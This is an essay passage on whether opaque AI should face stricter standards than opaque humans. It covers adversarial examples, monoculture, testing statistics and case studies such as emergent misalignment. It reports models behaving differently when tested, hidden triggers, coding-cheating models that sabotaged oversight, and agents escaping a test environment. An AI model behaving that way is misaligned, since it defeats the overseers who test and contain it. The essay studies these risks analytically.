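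Zerilli and colleagues defend premise 2 by appealing to what people normally accept as an explanation. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, her friends accept that reason without asking about her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour, by beliefs and desires, the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms can provide something comparable. A driver might learn from an insurer's system that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords wanted to hold back any system with a substantial impact on people's lives until it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers can't meet that standard, and that applying it could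 keep accurate tools out of the fields that would gain most from them.

They support a legal right to explanation, and want the standard of transparency to depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They also accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI systems became much more accurate and less biased than people.

### When a reason is not enough

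Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are sometimes inadequate for machines. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false signal about the plane's angle, and an automatic stability system responded by pushing the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. That description leaves out the design's heavy reliance on one sensor, which was the fault engineers needed to fix.

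Günther and Kasirzadeh grant that people can malfunction too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the right explanation is the disorder, not a wish to insult anyone. But nobody can yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of the brain, whereas engineers can often trace a machine's output to its design. Engineers can also change that design, which makes them more responsible for what a machine does than for what other people do. Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept that there is reason to make decisions as transparent as feasible. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that, because machines can often be made more transparent than people, we should by default expect more transparency from them.

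This works for machines that engineers can inspect, such as the stability system, whose rules people had written and could read. It doesn't help with a neural network that its makers can't explain.

For networks like that, Günther and Kasirzadeh have a separate argument. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₁₂₀₀, each standing for the colour of a pixel. One of the quantities it calculates along the way is

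*x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³,

and this helps determine whether the output is "dog". No ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs, corresponds to it. Turning one pixel blue might change the output for this picture and make no difference to the next, so a statement about that pixel doesn't help anyone predict what the classifier will do. A second program can approximate the calculation in plain words, but nobody can check whether the approximation is faithful. The kind of reason that Zerilli and colleagues consider sufficient may therefore not be available.

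This directly challenges premise 1, though Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave reasons that didn't match what had influenced their choices. Günther and Kasirzadeh propose explaining such a network by its design, but the design is least informative where they most need an explanation. An engineer can specify the number of layers and every weight without knowing why the network mistook a wolf for a dog. The argument also doesn't apply to everything a network does. People predict a chatbot's replies fairly well by treating it as if it were trying to answer their questions, even if they often misjudge where it will fail.

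### Reasons that people then live up to

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) accepts that people often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards. He argues that a made-up reason can become true, because the person who gave it tends to act on it from then on.

His evidence includes experiments that other philosophers have used to argue that human decisions are as opaque as a network's. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In follow-up studies, participants who chose again between the same faces tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, researchers convinced people that they had taken the opposite side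 on a policy. Many still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

Peters gives the example of a recruiter who turns down an applicant and cites a lack of relevant experience. Her colleagues will call her inconsistent if she then hires someone with no experience, so she starts to base her decisions on experience, as she said she did. The tools that explain opaque AI systems usually don't affect the systems they describe. A separate program alters the inputs, records how the outputs change and fits a simple model to the pattern. If that program gives a prisoner's age as the reason for a decision when the system is really using ethnicity, the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a judge who cites age and keeps to it will make her explanation truer over time.

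If Peters is right, premise 1 is false for people who repeatedly make similar decisions in front of others who hold them to the reasons they give. He doesn't claim that humans are more transparent in general, and he says he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. The experiments he relies on concern faces and policy opinions, which are very different from sentencing.

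The benefit also comes too late for some people. If a judge gave a harsh sentence because of a prejudice she wasn't aware of, her determination to be consistent may help the next defendant, but not the one already in prison. It may even make the prejudice harder to find, since her later decisions will fit the reason she gave for that sentence.

The contrast is less sharp for chatbots than for the systems Peters discusses. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including any reasons it has given, so those reasons can influence its later answers. But that influence usually ends with the conversation.

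### Is human opacity stable, uniform and safe?

Hill grants premise 1 for the sake of argument and attacks premise 2. He argues that even if two decision-makers are equally opaque, the hidden workings of one may be more dangerous than those of the other. No human official will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but some theorists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, fear that an AI system might carry out its instructions in some similarly strange way. It could also give plausible reasons for its decisions, as people do, and those reasons would hide the danger. Similarly, Hill argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while opaque AI may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

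Hill concludes that human opacity is stable, uniform and safe because human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, while AI systems change quickly and come from different data, methods and goals. He would be just as unwilling to trust a new kind of human who evolved as fast as AI and might care as little about other people, so his view isn't a prejudice in favour of humans.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model go wrong, are a good test of the claim about stability. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the network classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

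The method is training in reverse: the attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* inputs, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*xₙ*. Moving every input by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by

ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

No input has changed by more than ε, but the effects add up. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the total effect can be large even when each change is invisible. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that these networks behave enough like one for the attack to work.

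Anyone given time to look sees a panda in both photographs. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) did find that images altered to fool several networks also caused mistakes in people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second, but Hill is still right that these networks are unstable in a way that human vision is not. How much this matters depends on where the networks are used. Random specks of the same size rarely change the answer, so a hospital's scan reader is unlikely to be given such an image by accident, but people deliberately look for inputs that fool a spam filter.

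The claim that machine opacity is diverse has weaker support. Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that many images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data. This would be rare if each network went wrong in its own way.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors three language models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, made when forecasting 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82 for every pair of models, although three different companies had built them. The paper suggests that this is because the models learned from much of the same text, were fine-tuned in similar ways with human feedback, and have similar architectures. It also cautions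 that some answers may have been in the training data.

Correlations of that size are weaker evidence of a shared fault than they seem. Two people who know nothing and answer 50% to every question will make identical errors, 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't. If they instead guess randomly and independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the events happen, their errors will still correlate at 0.86 because both are measured against the same outcomes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one counts as independence, and on which models and questions one compares. A fairer test of Hill's claim would compare pairs of models with pairs of human forecasters on the same questions.

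Even if models do share their faults, that wouldn't justify premise 2. Hill counts uniformity in favour of human decision-makers, but it helps only when people already know the shared fault, as they often do from long familiarity with other people. When nobody has found the fault yet, checking one model against a second may not reveal the first one's mistakes.

"Safe" is the weakest of Hill's three terms. Unseen processes in human brains have contributed to wars and massacres, and a few leaders command nuclear weapons. A more defensible claim is that people know roughly how other people go wrong, and have built appeals, audits and elections with those failures in mind. Hill also allows that Bostrom may be mistaken about the danger from AI. His argument therefore doesn't establish that opaque AI is more dangerous than opaque humans, only that comparing their transparency can't settle which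 is more dangerous.

### One fault in a million copies

A judge hears one case at a time, while a company can run the same model in millions of places at once. Suppose ten banks each wrongly reject one good loan applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, each bank still makes as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes fall on the same people, so one good applicant in ten can't get a loan from any of them.

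Research on "algorithmic monoculture", the widespread use of one model or of models with shared parts, has found this pattern in theory and in data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the main results. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, less consistent evaluators would. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues developed a way to measure how far systems built from the same components exclude the same individuals.

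Shared faults also make a good track record less reassuring. Suppose a million human drivers each have a one in 100,000 chance of crashing on any given day. About ten will crash each day, so a month of figures is enough to estimate the risk. Now suppose one program drives all the cars, and each day there is a one in 100,000 chance that conditions trigger a fault that crashes every car at once. The long-run average is still ten crashes a day, but there would be an average of about 274 years without a crash before a million happened in one day. The program would have a 93% chance of a perfect record over its first 20 years.

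Human mistakes aren't independent either. Ten loan officers who grew up in the same town may all distrust the same families. Zerilli and colleagues add that some people's decisions also affect millions, since a supreme court's ruling binds every citizen and a head of government can send an army to war. They argue that if an algorithm's greater impact raises the stakes, a stricter standard should apply to any decision-maker, human or machine, with stakes that high. This is consistent, but it concedes most of what their opponents want, because a model that millions of people depend on would then face a much stricter standard than a local judge.

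Copying also has advantages. Once engineers find a fault, they can repair every copy with one update, whereas a court system has to retrain its judges one by one. Testers can submit the same loan application to a model a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, which they can't do with a loan officer who would remember it. In this respect an opaque model is easier to examine than an opaque person, although attackers can also test inputs on one copy until they find one that works on every copy.

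### Where the comparison holds

Premise 2 would be true if transparency were the only basis for deciding whom to trust, but people can usually also look at results, check an individual answer or draw on long experience of how such decision-makers fail. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on knowing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. A mathematician may have no idea where her proof came from, but her colleagues accept it because they can check every step, and they can check a machine's proof in the same way.

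So premise 2 is close enough to true for some systems. One example is a program that only checks for skin cancer, has done well in trials on patients like those it will be used on, doesn't change without new trials, and has its findings checked by a doctor. A patient who also insists on knowing how the program works inside is asking for more than she asks of the doctor. If the program is more accurate than the doctor, she could die as a result of that demand.

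Parole algorithms are a harder case. Officials can count how many released prisoners reoffend, but they never learn what the prisoners they kept in would have done. Human judges have the same problem. An algorithm used across a state will repeat its mistakes about the same kinds of prisoner in every prison, but those mistakes are easier to test for than the mistakes of a hundred judges. The algorithm's scale makes a higher standard reasonable, as Zerilli and colleagues would accept, and that standard could be met by thorough testing as well as by transparency.

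Premise 2 fails for a general-purpose model that acts without a person's approval, runs in many copies, is open to attack, and is replaced by a new version every few months. Its makers can test it, but the tests can't cover everything users will ask of it, and experience with one version may not carry over to the next. People also haven't had long to learn how such models go wrong. Being able to follow how the model works would make up for some of that missing experience. Judges are opaque too, but that is no evidence that the model is safe.

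## Is failure to understand a system evidence that it is dangerous?

A model's opacity doesn't show that it is unsafe. But some prominent people in AI argue that nobody should trust a powerful system that nobody understands, and basic probability helps show how strong that argument is.

### The argument from ignorance to danger

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, says the public is right to be concerned that developers don't understand their own AI systems. He compares training a model to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species, the light and the trellis, but not the plant's exact shape. When a language model does something its makers never intended, they usually can't say why. Like Wood and Rebera, Amodei argues that this makes such behaviour hard to predict or rule out.

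He makes a similar point about misuse. Developers can find a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim, as quoted by the law and security website Lawfare, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. One of their main reasons is that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they add that AI systems break many common assumptions about human inventions.

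Some people have denied that AI systems are poorly understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black box problem, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. Yudkowsky and Soares recount this in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. They answer the title's question "No" and report that researchers who study the insides of models at the top AI companies rejected the firm's claim.

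Amodei argues more modestly that opacity makes it hard to know how dangerous AI systems are. In 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in real use. He blamed opacity for this, because researchers couldn't catch deceitful reasoning inside a model. A critic might object that this makes the worry impossible to refute, since even finding nothing fits it. The objection is partly right. Finding nothing can't be a reason to worry more, but it is only slightly reassuring if the search would probably have missed the danger.

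### Evidence of danger, or missing evidence?

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Suppose 5% of firms are fraudulent, and an auditor can't follow the books of 60% of the fraudulent firms and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 firms, she can't follow the books of 30 fraudulent ones and 95 honest ones, so a firm whose books she can't follow has a 24% chance of being fraudulent (30 out of 125), up from 5%. Failure to understand is evidence of danger here because fraudsters have a reason to make their books confusing.

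Large neural networks are opaque for a different reason. Training produces billions of weights that nobody can interpret, whether the network is safe or dangerous. Learning that such a network is opaque therefore shouldn't change people's estimate of how likely it is to be dangerous. That estimate should rise only if dangerous networks are harder to understand than safe ones, and Amodei's argument doesn't depend on that. But because the network is opaque, people lack evidence that might have lowered their estimate.

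Secrecy is closer to the auditor's case. A company that won't publish its safety tests may be protecting a trade secret or withholding unfavorable results.

If opacity doesn't show that a network is likely to be dangerous, that claim needs another argument. A common one is that many internal mechanisms could produce the same good behaviour in training, but only some of them would keep producing it afterwards. Counting these mechanisms doesn't tell us how likely bad behaviour is, because training may arrive at some kinds far more easily than others. Amodei himself calls the theoretical arguments that deceit and power-seeking might emerge in AI vague. Some people find them compelling and others find them laughable, and he sympathises with both reactions.

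### What a clean test record rules out

The obvious way to check a system without understanding it is to test it. If it fails on a proportion *p* of inputs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record becomes hard to believe when this chance drops below 5%, which for small *p* happens when *np* is about 3. The largest failure rate that fits comfortably with a clean record is therefore about

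*p* = 3/*n*.

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, statisticians put the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate at 3/*n*. They call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has had no deaths or complications in 100 operations can be fairly sure that the risk is below 3%, but she can't conclude that it is zero.

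Mistaking the limit for an estimate of the risk can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a surgeon has tried a new operation on 40 patients without a death, while the old operation kills 5% of patients. The limit for the new one is 7.5%, so a surgeon who took that as its death rate would go back to the old one. But if the new operation were as deadly as the old one, the chance of no deaths in 40 patients would have been only 13%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against such misplaced caution and recommends starting from everything people already know about the risk, then updating on the results.

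Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before chatbots. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems in civil airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure to confirm with 95% confidence that a system met it, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

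Littlewood and Strigini used a method that takes account of what the tester believed beforehand. For a tester with no prior opinion, the chance that a program with *t*₀ clean hours behind it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To justify much better odds, the tester needs strong grounds for confidence in the program before the test begins.

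Engineers can get those grounds for a bridge by building it to carry far more weight than it ever will. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, because a program usually fails on a specific, non-obvious combination of events rather than from too much strain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

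A developer's good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a developer's first eight systems all met the standard and the tester knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will meet it too. They consider even that optimistic, because the ninth may differ from the others in some way that matters. An attempted repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so some of the evidence for a program's reliability has to be gathered again after a repair. AI companies that retrain a model every few months have the same problem.

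The programs Littlewood and Strigini had in mind were mostly ones that people had written and could read, so being able to read a program does not guarantee that anyone can show it is safe. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible. But the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is sound and whether the testers' software recognises a failure when one occurs. The limit on what anyone can show about a system depends on the system itself and on what other evidence people can collect about it, and they rejected a common reading of their earlier paper as having set a fixed numerical limit.

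### What an inspection would add

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new AI system has a serious fault that appears on one input in 10,000. Its makers run 3,000 tests and see nothing wrong.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 systems like this one have the fault. A faulty system passes all 3,000 tests with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%, so about 370 of the 500 pass, along with all 9,500 sound systems. The chance that a system with a clean record is faulty is therefore 370 out of 9,870, or about 3.8%, only slightly lower than the 5% chance before testing.

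Now suppose the makers can also inspect the system's internal workings, and an inspection catches 80% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Of the 370 faulty systems that passed the tests, 74 would also pass the inspection. The chance of a fault in a system that passes both is 74 out of 9,574, or about 0.8%. To reduce it that far by testing alone, the makers would need about 16,000 more clean tests.

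Some faults never appear in testing, however many tests are run. A fault might depend on a condition the testers didn't think to include, such as a particular date, or the model might behave differently when it detects a test. Amodei says that looking for deceit by talking to a model is like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The questioner may learn something from how he answers, but the answer itself is unreliable.

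| Evidence | Chance of a fault that fires on 1 input in 10,000 | Chance of a fault that is silent under test |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 5% |
| 3,000 clean tests | 3.8% | 5% |
| 30,000 clean tests | 0.3% | 5% |
| 3,000 clean tests and a clean inspection | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Opacity is a problem because it prevents people from inspecting how a system works. More testing can make up for this when a fault appears at random, but not when the fault stays hidden during tests. This is why opacity matters more if the fear is deception than if it is ordinary mistakes.

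The figures depend on the inspection catching 80% of faults, including those that the tests missed, which was still only a goal in 2025. Amodei reported that researchers at Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Passing an inspection that caught only 10% of faults would lower the chance of a fault from 3.8% to 3.4%, so a model that nobody could inspect would be only slightly more likely to have one. Makers can also spoil a good inspection by training the model to pass it. Amodei recommends treating inspections like a hidden exam and being very hesitant to train on their results.

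The result also depends heavily on the assumed 5% starting chance of a fault. Someone who starts at 50% would still be at 43% after 3,000 clean tests, while someone who starts at 0.1% would end at 0.07%. People who disagree about AI before the tests will therefore disagree almost as much after them. A trustworthy inspection would reduce that disagreement more, and Amodei expects that any conclusive evidence of danger would probably come from interpretability.

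### How likely does harm have to be?

Whether 3.8% is too high depends on what is at stake. As with the habit of sensing enemies who aren't there, caution is the better choice when the chance of harm exceeds *c*/(*c* + *L*), where *c* is the loss from holding back a sound system and *L* is the loss from releasing a faulty one. For simplicity, this assumes that a faulty system is certain to cause *L* if its makers release it.

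If the loss from releasing a dangerous system is 100 times the loss from holding back a safe one, the threshold is just under 1%. The makers should then hold back the system at 3.8% and release it at 0.8%, so their decision depends on the inspection. If the loss is ten times as large, the threshold is about 9% and they can release the system without an inspection. If it is 1,000 times as large, the threshold is about 0.1% and they should hold the system back even after a clean inspection.

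In this example, the inspection changes the decision only if the loss is between about 26 and 128 times what is lost by holding back. An online shop can reasonably use an opaque program to recommend books. But a program that can launch missiles might be too dangerous to release even if an inspection like this one found nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the loss would be everyone's death, which pushes the threshold close to zero. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* questions whether a superhuman AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone, and argues that people could keep control far more easily than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. The two sides disagree about *L* and the chance of harm, but both can accept that AI systems are opaque.

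A very large *L* also makes the formula hard to use. If the loss is big enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance justifies caution, so people could block almost any invention by describing a terrible enough disaster. Caution may also do harm. If an AI system would have helped to find a cure for a disease, holding it back could lead to many deaths.

### Unknown odds

The formula treats a 4% chance the same whether it is based on long experience or a guess. But most people prefer known odds to unknown ones, a tendency called ambiguity aversion, and this could make them wary of an opaque system even if they don't think it is especially likely to fail.

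Daniel Ellsberg described the standard case in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second contains 100 balls, all red or black, in an unknown mixture. A player wins a prize if a ball of her chosen colour comes out. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn either way. They seem to think the chance of red in the second urn is below a half when they bet on red, and the chance of black is below a half when they bet on black. The two chances must add up to one, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

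Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found that the preference for known odds depends heavily on comparing them with unknown ones. In an experiment in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), they asked students how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 in a game like Ellsberg's. Students who considered both versions offered about $24 for the known odds and $15 for the unknown ones. Students who considered only one version offered about $18, whichever version it was. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin later found that the gap shrinks without a comparison but doesn't disappear.

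If unease about AI works the same way, a diagnostic program should worry patients more when they compare it with a familiar doctor than when they consider it alone. The program makes just as many mistakes in either case, so a difference would be evidence against the view that unease tracks risk. But Fox and Tversky studied small gambles, and people may think differently about their health.

Economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is irrational. Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that a player can toss a coin to choose her colour. She then has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever is in it, so she has no reason to pay more for the first. Itzhak Gilboa and others answer that when people have no basis for a precise probability, it isn't especially rational to act as if they had one.

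Raiffa's trick works because the player can bet on either colour, but someone who doesn't know whether an AI system is safe can't toss a coin to get an even chance whatever the truth is. Even people with no special dislike of ambiguity also have a good reason to prefer known odds when many people will depend on the same system. Suppose one program is known to harm 1% of patients, each independently of the others, while another has a 90% chance of harming nobody and a 10% chance of harming one patient in ten. For a single patient, the risk is 1% with either program. A hospital that treats 1,000 patients can expect about ten injuries with the first program, give or take a few. With the second it will probably have none, but there is a 10% chance of about 100. A hospital that could cope with ten injuries but not with 100 should choose the first. It might also wait, if a small trial could show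 whether the second program is harmless.

### Trusting what works

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody understood. The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. He concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, showing that something works can matter more than explaining how.

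The history of aspirin supports both sides. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971. Only around 1980 did researchers link it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Eighty years of use had not revealed the danger, as one would expect from the rule of three when a harm is rare and easy to mistake for something else. Understanding the mechanism had not revealed it either. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who had similar viral infections without it. That comparison is closer to the kind of evidence London recommends than to an explanation of how the drug works.

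A drug also stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, and it can't behave better because it is being tested. An AI system can change with each new version, and testing may not reveal its faults. London's argument is stronger for a fixed program with a narrow task than for a general-purpose model.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that doctors can justifiably trust an opaque algorithm if the process that produces its results is reliable. Their signs of reliability are validation, robustness checks, the algorithm's track record and expert knowledge. Together these provide more than a count of clean tests. They include the kind of outside evidence that Littlewood and Strigini thought a tester needs, and they can lower the chance of a fault before testing starts. They offer little protection against a fault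 that no expert has thought of and no earlier use has triggered.

Uwe Peters doesn't think scientists need complete transparency either. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he replies to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that scientists can't rationally trust results from opaque AI because nobody can take responsibility for how the system reached them. Peters points out that scientists already take responsibility for conclusions from incomplete data, even though any such conclusion may be a false positive or a false negative. He thinks trust should come in degrees that depend on how much uncertainty is left, which fits the probability calculation well.

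Peters also argues that reliability is not enough. He wants relevant experts to validate the model, scientists to help design it, developers to monitor it, and explanations of its outputs to be reasonably faithful to how it works. Developers can test an explanation by hiding the features it mentions and checking whether the model's performance drops, and they can compare several explanation methods. Peters accepts that none of these methods is foolproof. Together they allow a partial inspection, which can make up for some of the model's opacity. How much depends on how many faults they would catch, which Peters does not estimate.

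Amodei calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that markets are "grown" too, and that no individual fully understands or controls them. Amodei himself lists economies among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. The comparison shows that people can live with a powerful system they don't understand, but not that doing so is safe, since markets crash. People have had centuries to learn how markets fail, and have set up central banks and deposit insurance to limit the damage.

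Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hope for something similar with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread slowly through the fields where mistakes are most dangerous. They put more weight on controls around the model, such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on its permissions, than on getting the model itself right. These controls reduce *L* in the formula, or stop a fault from causing harm, without anyone having to understand the model.

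Nuclear engineers have worked this way for decades. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however reliable it seems. A plant that needs greater reliability must also have separate safety mechanisms. This approach works only if those mechanisms still work when the software fails, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to contain them.

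### When ignorance justifies caution

We can infer that an opaque system is dangerous only if we have an independent reason to think a serious fault is reasonably likely. The fault must also be one that testing would probably miss and an inspection might have caught. Even then, caution is worth its drawbacks only if the harm would be large and hard to contain or reverse.

A program that sorts holiday photographs meets almost none of these conditions. Suppose it has the fault from the worked example, and people use it on a million photographs a day. The fault will appear about 100 times on the first day, someone will complain, and the company can fix it. Sorting a photograph wrongly does little harm, so the company can learn from such mistakes after they happen.

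The first serious mistake by an agent that manages a power grid could be a disaster. If its makers also replace it every few months, and it faces situations that no tester could reproduce, a clean record is weak evidence of what it will do next. In that case, being unable to inspect the agent is a good reason for caution, even if the chance of a fault is only a few per cent.

Putting a person in charge of such an agent may not solve the problem. Wood and Rebera note that a supervisor may not understand a system well enough to see that it has gone wrong, may trust it too readily, or may be too slow to intervene, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading. They still think good judgement and training can make some opaque systems safe enough to use. But a supervisor who can't tell a good decision from a bad one before it takes effect does little to reduce the chance of harm.

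## What have opaque systems turned out to conceal?

The case for caution about opaque systems depends on how often they hide serious faults and how often an inspection would find them. Neither rate can be calculated from a formula, but the known cases give a rough idea of both. It is easier to estimate how often inspections would find faults.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The researchers scored each model by the chance that it would rank a patient who died as riskier than one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A neural network scored 0.86, while a much simpler weighted sum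 of the patient's details scored 0.77.

A third model, trained on the same data, consisted of if-then rules that anyone could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, it would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

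The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and worried that it might have learned others that no readable rule had revealed, so they recommended the less accurate model. More testing would not have helped, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same intensive care.

This famous case is weaker evidence against opacity than people often suppose. Nobody saw the fault in the network itself, and no patient came to harm. In 2015 Caruana and his colleagues built a readable model that scored about 0.86 on pneumonia patients. It had the asthma fault too, but because the model was readable, a doctor could notice the fault and remove it.

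Zech and colleagues (2018), writing in *PLOS Medicine*, found a hidden weakness in an opaque model for detecting pneumonia. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. A network trained on both sets scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

Part of the explanation was that the networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, with over 99.9% accuracy. About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, against about 1% at the National Institutes of Health. A program could therefore have reached 0.86 on the combined set just by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher score, without examining the lungs. Zech and colleagues found this by testing the networks at a third hospital, and didn't have to understand the whole network to do so. A hospital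 that trusted the original score would have discovered the problem only when it used the networks on its own patients.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can have stranger hidden faults. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples of replies containing code with security holes that the replies didn't mention. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained this way begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the rate of such responses as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

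Betley and colleagues also presented the same code as material for a security course, and the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. In another version, the model gave such answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a normal model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, looked for the cause inside the model. They produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

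They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and increased each one in the original model. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Increasing one of them, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original model give malicious answers, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature's activity also distinguished the misaligned models from the normal ones, and sometimes revealed misalignment before the researchers' behavioural tests did. Training the misaligned models on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

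This is one of interpretability's best results, but the researchers already knew which models had gone wrong and could compare them with the originals. Someone inspecting a new model usually doesn't know whether it has a fault or what the fault might be.

The fault may also be uncommon outside the laboratory. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written documents didn't reliably produce misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. The OpenAI team also tested models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they didn't become malicious in general.

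### What written reasoning leaves out

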